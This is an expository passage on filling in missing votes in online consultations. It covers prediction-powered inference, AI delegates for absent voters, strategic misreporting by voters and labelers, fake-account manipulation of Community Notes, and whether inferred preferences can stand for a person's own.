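Prediction-powered inference combines a model's predictions for many people with real answers from a random sample of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimate of a mean:

θ̂ = (average prediction for the N people outside the sample) − (average of prediction minus real answer for the n people in the sample)

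The second term, which they call the rectifier, measures how far the model is off on average. In the previous section, the correction for group C with 40 held-out votes followed the same logic. The 95% confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 · √( σ²(f − Y) / n + σ²(f) / N )

where f is the prediction, Y is the real answer (1 or 0) and σ² stands for the variance.

In a hypothetical consultation with 10,400 participants, the organiser picks 400 at random and asks them directly about the tax on air travel, and 56% support it. The model's average prediction is 65% for these 400 people and 66% for the other 10,000. The rectifier is 65 − 56 = 9 points, so the estimate is 66 − 9 = 57%. This is one point above the sample's 56%, because the model's predictions suggest that the sample had, by chance, a slightly smaller share of supporters than the rest.

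| Estimate | Approval | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 66% | ±0.6 points |
| Sample alone | 56% | ±4.9 points |
| Prediction-powered | 57% | ±4.0 points |

These margins assume that σ²(f) is 0.09 and σ²(f − Y) is 0.16. Using the predictions alone gives by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin is centered on the wrong number. With the correction, the 10,000 filled-in cells are worth about 200 additional real answers, which is still useful.

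The formula makes no assumption about how the model works, and *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies it to survey answers simulated by language models. However, Song, Kluger and colleagues show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), using data on house prices, that the intervals become too narrow if the same answers are used to train the model and to correct it. A latent factor model would normally train on every vote available, so the organiser has to keep the sampled votes out of the training data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to use them for both purposes. The software divides the sampled answers into, say, ten parts and trains the model ten times, each time leaving out one part and predicting the answers in it.

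Bad predictions can also make the estimate less precise than the sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the model's contribution by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. With λ = 0.5, the estimate above would be 56.5%. Very small samples remain a problem because the software must also estimate λ. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, predictions help only if their correlation with the n real answers exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.05 with 400 answers and 0.5 with six, which is roughly how many a Remesh statement gets.

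The sample must also be random in practice, but an organiser who chooses people at random can't make them all answer. If 320 of the 400 reply and 56% of those agree, approval in the full sample could be anywhere from 45% to 65%, depending on how many of the other 80 agree. Prediction-powered inference doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Song and colleagues found that when answers were missing not at random, every method they tried was biased, including the plain sample average. Following up with the 80 people who didn't reply may therefore improve the estimate more than a better model would.

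Asking 400 people about each of Eurhope's 4,366 statements would take 1.75 million answers, about twice as many votes as Lequeu and colleagues counted. For the 27 popular and divisive ideas the organisers reported, it would take 10,800. In a large consultation, inference is probably best used to find promising statements, which the organiser then checks with new random samples. The organiser can't reuse the votes that put a statement on the shortlist, because it may have got there partly through luck.

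The correction applies to the population's average and provides little information about Ben. *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing* (Jiang and Liu, 2026) treats correcting predictions for individuals as a separate task, judged by errors on individual answers rather than by confidence intervals. The paper cites studies in which people who answered the same question twice gave the same answer only about 80% of the time, which limits how accurately any method can predict individual answers.

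### Voting for people who are absent

When a group votes repeatedly, a member who misses a round leaves an entire row of that round's table empty. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each member a model that votes when they are away. The model learns how much weight the member gives to features such as cost and feasibility from their past approvals, then approves the options that score above their usual threshold.

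Absences are especially problematic for voting rules designed to be fair over time. Under one such rule, Perpetual Consensus, everyone starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 each round, and those who approved the winner split a deduction equal to the number of voters. If 10 of 20 voters approved it, each of them loses 2. If the rule treats absent people as approving nothing, they lose no weight, so someone who misses the first five rounds enters the sixth with a weight of 6.

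In simulations with 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and 6 in a minority, Shah and colleagues found that absences generally made outcomes less fair. Members waited longer for a decision they approved of, and influence was usually less equal. When delegates voted for absent members, both measures were typically not significantly different from those with full turnout. The delegates remained effective until members missed about half the votes, which left too little data to learn from.

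The simulation's conditions favoured the delegates. The simulated voters chose options using essentially the same formula that the delegates fitted, and their preferences never changed. Voters in the majority and the minority were equally likely to be absent, and absences were unrelated to what was on the ballot. In a real committee, members may stay away because they dislike all the options or expect to lose. A delegate trained only on the meetings a member attended would then learn from an unrepresentative sample of that member's opinions. Shah and colleagues also measured how often delegates changed the result, but they used a lenient standard, counting a decision as unchanged if it matched the outcome under either full or partial turnout.

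### When misreporting pays

Arrow's theorem shows that combining rankings is hard even when they are sincere. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, concerns voters who may misreport their rankings. It shows that if at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, any rule that always picks a single winner either lets one voter decide every outcome or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting.

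The earlier Borda count example shows how a voter can gain by misreporting a ranking. Three people ranked railways first, research second and defence last, while two ranked research first, defence second and railways last. Research won by 7 points to 6. If one of the three moves research to last place, research and railways tie at 6. If ties go to the option that comes first alphabetically, railways wins, and that voter gets their favourite by understating how much they like research. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a reward model trained on pooled choices also follows the Borda count, so people who supply those choices can have a similar incentive to misreport.

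*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* extends the problem to AI systems that learn by watching people. For example, a heating system might observe how people set the radiators in their own rooms and then heat a shared hall to the average. Ana likes 18 degrees and Carla likes 22, so the hall should be at 20. But if Carla sets her radiator to 26, the average becomes 22, which is what she wants. The paper shows that for a common family of learning methods, a computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration, so the difficulty of the calculation can't be relied on to prevent manipulation.

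As a remedy, it proposes learning from choices that affect people directly, apart from what the system learns from them. Carla has to sit in a 26-degree room to get her way, and if that bothers her enough, she will be honest. In an election with three voters and three options, giving these direct consequences as much weight as the final outcome reduced the share of preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth. A vote in an online consultation has no such consequences. The earlier *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* paper points out that direct consequences matter less the more often the system acts on what it has learned. An AI system that took millions of actions based on one set of answers would therefore give people a strong reason to exaggerate.

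*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem with k people who label responses to train an AI model. It proves that a single strategic labeler can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. It also proves that a method that never rewards misreporting can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. This is because such a method must either let one labeler dictate the outcome, which may suit only that labeler, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be bad.

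The paper's own method leaves people a small incentive to misreport. It estimates a separate reward for each person and then takes the median on each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. In the heating example, if a third person likes 19 degrees, the median of 18, 19 and 22 is 19, and it stays at 19 whatever higher temperature Carla reports. However, the median also ignores how far from 19 Carla's real preference is. The method needs a lot of data from each person. Part of its error bound is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of people and n is the number of comparisons per person, so keeping that part constant with ten times as many people takes 100 times as many comparisons from each. Few consultations could collect that many. The guarantees also assume that the AI system can adjust each feature independently of the others.

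People may also answer carelessly because effort brings them no benefit. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose encouraging effort and honesty through a framework based on agreement between annotators, but they have not yet proved that it works. Any scheme that rewards people for agreeing with others risks discouraging those with unusual views.

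### When a vote changes other people's predictions

A fake account adds one vote to an ordinary count, but in an inferred opinion matrix it can also change the predicted votes of real people. Suppose 18 of a group's 30 members support a statement, but only five have voted, three of them in favour. The model predicts 60% approval, which happens to be right. Then three fake accounts that look like members of the group vote against the statement.

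| | Before | With three fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 members have voted | 60% | 55% |
| Five members have voted, the model predicts the rest | 60% | 38% |

In the second row, the model uses the fake votes when predicting the views of the 25 people who haven't voted. It now predicts that most of them oppose the statement, though none of them has changed their mind. With a lowest-group score, this could be enough to eliminate the statement.

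Recommender systems face this problem because they also predict one person's preferences from other people's. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes fake profiles whose ratings are designed to change how often a system recommends a particular item. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) found that common nearest-neighbour methods, which rely on similar users, can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while certain linear methods are relatively robust. It also proved that the distortion shrinks as honest ratings accumulate. New statements and small groups are therefore the easiest to distort, and they are also where inference is most useful. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) treats reconstructing a whole table of preferences as unattainable when the data are noisy and some participants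 are adversaries.

Community Notes computes its bridging score with a latent factor model, so studies of it give some idea of the risk in practice. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter et al., 2026) found that coordinated accounts could make some lower-quality notes appear to have support from people with opposing views. It examined only the core model, and the real system has other safeguards. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu et al., 2025) simulated dishonest raters who vote down helpful notes, and found that a minority of 5–20% could keep targeted notes from appearing. The system has a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions. In the simulations, the filter worked when there were few dishonest raters but failed once they made up about 12%, because they were then influencing the decisions used to judge them. Such a filter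 could also remove honest people with minority opinions.

Each of the other defences also has a drawback. Stricter identity checks make fake accounts harder to create, but they exclude some legitimate participants. Requiring more votes or a higher score before accepting a statement delays good statements along with bad ones. Publishing the data and the code lets outsiders find weaknesses, as Selvam and colleagues did, but also helps people who want to exploit them. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) caps the effect of any one voter on a score at a fixed amount L, so F dishonest voters can move it by at most F × L. The cap also applies to honest voters, so a small group with a serious objection has less influence.

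Another option is to predict each person's opinions from their own votes alone, as artificial delegates do. Fake accounts then can't change the predictions for real people, although they still add their own votes. But the model also can't learn from patterns of agreement between people, which is the main reason for using latent factors.

Selvam and colleagues consider random sampling especially promising, and X has adopted a version of it. Anyone can still rate a note, but X also calculates a second score using only the ratings it requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note. When X requests ratings from a random 1% of accounts, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of votes into the sample. Consultation organisers could use one random sample both for this check and for prediction-powered inference.

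Sampling can't remove fake accounts that are among the participants. If they make up 5% of all accounts, they will make up about 5% of the sample and can shift an approval rate by up to five points. Non-response makes this worse. If every fake account replies but only half of the real people do, the fake share of the answers rises to 9.5%.

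## Whether an inferred preference can stand for a person's own

Suppose an organiser has excluded every fake account, and a random sample confirms the model's approval rates. The completed table still lists Ben as opposing a European army, although he has never voted on the question. The population estimate may be right, but it is less clear what entitles anyone to count this opinion as Ben's.

### What a predicted vote lacks

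When Ben votes, he chooses the answer that is recorded under his name. A predicted vote depends on how other people voted and how someone set up the model. Ben may not know the prediction exists. If he finds out, he will find it hard to contest, because it is based on thousands of other people's answers and can change overnight without his doing anything. He might also have voted differently from the prediction after hearing the arguments.

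Some of these complaints apply even if the prediction is correct. Ben might lean against an army and still prefer to abstain because he knows little about defence. *Generative AI voting*, a study of AI systems that vote on people's behalf, doesn't advocate using them to replace people who choose to abstain. It argues that life experience and personal choices shape a human vote in ways AI can't replicate. Inference can also overwrite an answer someone gave. Lequeu and colleagues discard neutral votes and then predict "agree" or "disagree" for every empty cell, so a participant who voted neutral is assigned an opinion they declined to express.

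People who like the idea of AI in government haven't thereby agreed to having their votes guessed in a consultation. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* cites a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries, in which 25% favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In a 2024 study, more than 60% would have approved of giving an AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest.

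### Revel and Pénigaud's case against binding use

The most developed argument comes from Revel and Pénigaud, in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), which appeared in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026. It has three main premises:

- The collective will is indeterminate. Reasonable aggregation rules give different results from the same preferences, and theorists don't agree on what the general will is.
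- Preferences depend on context. People may vote one way in secret and another in public, and neither vote is obviously the real one, since secrecy protects voters from pressure while publicity makes them answerable.
- Democracy needs a gap between the people and whoever speaks for them. A government that claimed to know perfectly what people want could silence its opponents in the people's own name.

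Because of the last premise, they worry more about a claim that policy perfectly matches public opinion than about an imperfect match. They follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in separating informal public debate, where people discover problems and reasons, from the institutions that make binding decisions and have to justify them. They think a computed picture of opinion belongs in the informal debate and can put pressure on institutions, but shouldn't replace their decisions.

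They also give more specific reasons. People can consent only to rules they understand, and everyone can follow a vote count, while hardly anyone could follow how a language model turns a paragraph into a score. Citizens should share control equally and be able to hold somebody responsible. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, but it can't be held responsible for its choices as an official or a judge can. If people came to think of the software as wiser than themselves, nobody would feel qualified to disagree with it.

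I find the point about understanding weaker for latent factor models than for language models.

 

Revel and Pénigaud's own comparison lists Polis, Remesh and Community Notes as interpretable, and outsiders can at least rerun a published formula. The point about responsibility depends on the institution, since a parliament that adopts an inferred result can answer for it as long as it doesn't blame the software.

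Lequeu and colleagues credit Revel and Pénigaud with the idea that inference can create artificial consensus or artificial conflict. If 90% of people in cities and 20% in villages want a congestion charge, a model that predicts 60% in both places creates an artificial consensus. If real support is 65% in both and the model predicts 90% in cities and 40% in villages, it creates an artificial conflict. The distortion measured on real consultations is large enough to make both a practical concern.

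An aggregation rule can create a false consensus even when no preferences are inferred. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who agree completely within each party and not at all across parties, except that one Republican and one Democrat share a few other views. A lowest-group score, which rates a statement by its support in the party that supports it least, would give 1% to a statement that only those two people support and 0% to one that every Republican and no Democrat supports, so it would rank the first statement higher.

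### The case for filling the gaps

Organisers who don't infer missing votes usually have to work with an incomplete set, and every way of handling the gaps, including leaving them empty, favours some statements over others. Eurhope's organisers chose their popular ideas from proposals with many votes, so a proposal submitted in September had less time to qualify than one submitted in May, however many people would have supported it. But without a minimum number of votes, a proposal with two votes, both in favour, would rank first with 100% support.

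Inference lets a statement that few people have seen compete with the rest. Suppose a proposal for more night buses arrives late and gets 20 votes, 15 of them from people who usually support spending on transport. Of these, 14 agree, as does one of the other five, so approval is 75%. If only a quarter of all participants usually support such spending, a better estimate is

0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 20% = 38%

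The 20% is based on five votes and could easily be wrong, but the 75% is misleading too. Revel and Pénigaud's first premise supports this defence, because if no procedure can reveal the true collective will, a raw vote count can't either.

Representatives also routinely speak for people who haven't stated a view. A member of parliament who says that the constituency wants better trains has asked only a few of its residents. But voters can remove the MP at the next election, and the MP's claim is about the constituency, not about Ben. An organiser who publishes only totals makes a similar claim, and much of the objection on Ben's behalf then no longer applies. It still applies when software acts on the individual prediction, as when an artificial delegate votes for an absent member.

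### Mapping, agenda-setting and binding decisions

A map of opinion is the easiest use to defend, because people can dispute it and don't have to obey it. Revel and Pénigaud warn, however, that leaders could use such knowledge to justify their platforms after the fact. Blair and colleagues suggest another modest use, putting people with different views in the same discussion group. They cite research finding that discussions are best when disagreement is moderate. If the software misjudges Ben, he ends up in a less suitable group but can still speak for himself.

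Mistakes in setting an agenda are harder to notice. If a wrong prediction keeps a statement off the shortlist, its supporters may never learn that it had a chance. An organiser could reserve a few places for statements chosen at random or requested by enough participants.

Critics and several developers agree that inferred preferences should not stand in for people's own in binding decisions. Blair and colleagues write that nobody should use preference embeddings such as theirs as a basis for binding decisions, or treat them as a perfect representation of anyone's considered judgement. Lequeu and colleagues say that inference can only complement a consultation that already has broad and representative participation.

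This distinction is hard to maintain for an AI system that acts on its own. Konya and colleagues want the most powerful systems to align the future with the will of humanity, but people could not vote on every action of a system that takes millions a minute. If the system acts directly on a predicted preference, no parliament considers the prediction first. People could vote on general rules and let the system infer how they would want to apply them, with a right of appeal. But people who agree on a rule often disagree about how to apply it, so the system would still settle some contested questions by inference.

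### Views that form while people answer

Ben might also change his mind about the votes he did cast, so unstable preferences are a problem for every consultation. Inference makes the problem larger, because each Eurhope participant's roughly 16 quick votes are used to infer some 4,350 further opinions. If discussion changes which opinions people tend to hold together, patterns learned from quick votes may no longer predict what people would think afterwards.

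Psychologists have long argued that people facing an unfamiliar question often construct a preference instead of looking one up. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system around this idea. In their main study, 21 people judged whether a computer-controlled character behaved respectfully while collecting apples in a small grid of orchards, each belonging to a different character. The procedure had four steps:

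1. The participant saw a few varied examples and explained whether each was respectful.
2. GPT-3.5 suggested which features the participant seemed to rely on, and others to consider. The participant responded, and could revise their definition once.
3. The system asked about the example it was least sure of. It measured uncertainty as 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, where p₁ and p₀ are the model's probabilities for "respectful" and "disrespectful".
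4. GPT-3.5 used the whole conversation to judge new examples.

Seven of the 21 went back to revise their definition. In interviews, several said they had started with a simple rule, such as staying in one's own orchard, and had added more rules as they met examples that challenged it. Others kept their original view. In a second study, on whom a self-driving car should protect in an unavoidable accident, one of nine participants went back.

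After the dialogue, participants labelled 50 scenarios, which served to train and test the different methods.

| Method | Respectful behaviour (balanced accuracy) | Self-driving car (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Similar method without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network for each person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network for everyone, 30 labels per person | 48% | 77% |

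The dialogue used only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. It did best where people disagreed about what respect meant, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set of features. Ordinary training on more labels did better where people agreed more. Neither study tested a latent factor model, and all 30 participants came from one university.

The system's influence may also explain the gain from reflection. The system suggested criteria to people just before they labelled the scenarios, so it may have influenced the judgements it then predicted. Having another group label the scenarios without any dialogue would help separate reflection from influence, and having people label the scenarios again a month later would show whether their new views lasted.

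Revel and Pénigaud face the same difficulty with their proposed "AI Reflectors", in which a language model would question people about their political views, offer facts and counterarguments, and then summarise everyone's considered opinions. They cite a 2024 study in which conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories over the long run. An AI that can change minds might help people think, which would be encouraging, but it would be alarming if it merely persuaded them.

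Dialogue also takes far more time than voting. The dialogues about respect lasted 16 minutes on average, so holding one with every Eurhope participant would take about 14,500 hours. Organisers could instead hold dialogues with a few hundred randomly chosen people and compare any change in their votes with any change in a group that had no dialogue.

### Who has a row and who writes the columns

A model can fill in cells only for the people and statements in the table. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes two overlapping groups of possible principals. "Shareholders" build, deploy, regulate, use or profit from an AI system, and "stakeholders" are the people it affects. LaCroix expects the most serious misalignment where the people affected are not the ones in charge.

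Eurhope invited people aged 15 to 35. A tax on air travel would also affect older people, but the table of answers has no rows for them. Filling in the missing answers makes their absence easier to overlook, because everyone in the table then appears to have answered everything.

LaCroix argues that a system can be well aligned with one principal and badly aligned with another, so the useful question is whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". He also proposes, as a structural claim rather than a theorem, that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread more widely and affect more diverse people. A larger consultation might therefore use data more efficiently and still be less able to serve everyone. His framework helps to identify who is missing, but it doesn't determine how much weight each of them should have.

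Control over which proposals people can vote on matters as much. Eurhope's moderators rejected 756 of the 5,069 proposals, and no model can infer support for a proposal that was left out. Some rejections were presumably necessary. The organisers also chose the opening question. Revel and Pénigaud cite sociologists who argue that pollsters shape opinion by deciding which issues deserve a survey, and they note that citizens' assemblies have struggled to redefine the questions sponsors give them. They hope open-ended answers will free people from such framing, and their comparison lists AI Reflectors as free of it. That seems too optimistic, because a language model also frames the issue when it selects which facts and counterarguments to offer.

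### What three safeguards would repair

Organisers could disclose which opinions are predictions, let people correct their own, and put final proposals to a direct vote.

| Safeguard | What it repairs | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers and participants don't know which opinions are guesses | Wrong guesses |
| Correction | A false opinion stands under someone's name | Errors that nobody checks, and possibly the totals |
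| Direct vote | Nobody has authorised the result | Good proposals that never reached the ballot |

Some disclosures would be startling. The next table uses the counts from Lequeu and colleagues and treats neutral votes as empty cells, as they do.

| Consultation | Votes per person | Predictions per person | Share of the table predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurhope | 16 | 4,350 | 99.6% |
| Right to assemble (Remesh) | 25 | 1,271 | 98.1% |
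| Uber regulation in Taiwan (Polis) | 26 | 171 | 86.8% |
| German taxation | 15 | 10 | 38.3% |

A figure for an average Eurhope proposal would carry the label "204 votes, 54,217 predictions". Organisers should also give both counts for each group, since a group's approval rate may be based on two or three votes.

A right to correct every prediction would defeat the purpose of inference, because checking them all would take a Eurhope participant about as long as voting on every statement. Checking only the 27 popular and divisive ideas would take less than five minutes. Seeing a prediction might sway Ben, so it would be better to ask for his view first, but then he would just be voting. The dialogue system of Blair, Larson and Law suggests letting people correct the few reasons that the software attributes to them instead of thousands of separate opinions.

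Letting people correct their own records can make the total less accurate, even when every correction is right. Suppose a model predicts that 600 of 1,000 people agree with a statement. If 100 of those 600 actually disagree and 100 of the other 400 actually agree, the predicted total is still right. But if half of the people wrongly listed as supporters correct their records and only a tenth of those wrongly listed as opponents do, the total falls to 600 − 50 + 10 = 560. Organisers should therefore let people correct their own records but estimate approval rates from a random sample.

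A direct vote gives a result authority that predictions can't, at least among the people who can vote. The 2023 policy process on AI assistants ended with such a vote. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that Revel and Pénigaud describe, combines predictions with voting. A language model writes candidate statements from people's opinions, personal reward models predict how each participant would rank them, and the participants themselves rank the top four. They then comment on the winner, and the process repeats. DeepMind tested it on groups of about five, and Revel and Pénigaud doubt that training a separate reward model for each person could work for large groups.

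A single yes-or-no vote on a whole package leaves the organiser with considerable power, because people may accept a package they would rather change. Adding a rival proposal to the ballot, chosen using only the votes people actually cast, would give them an alternative and show whether inference had improved the shortlist.

Corrections and extra votes need staff, money and someone with the authority to require them. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation. Disclosing which votes are inferred requires much less, because the software already has to track which cells hold real votes.
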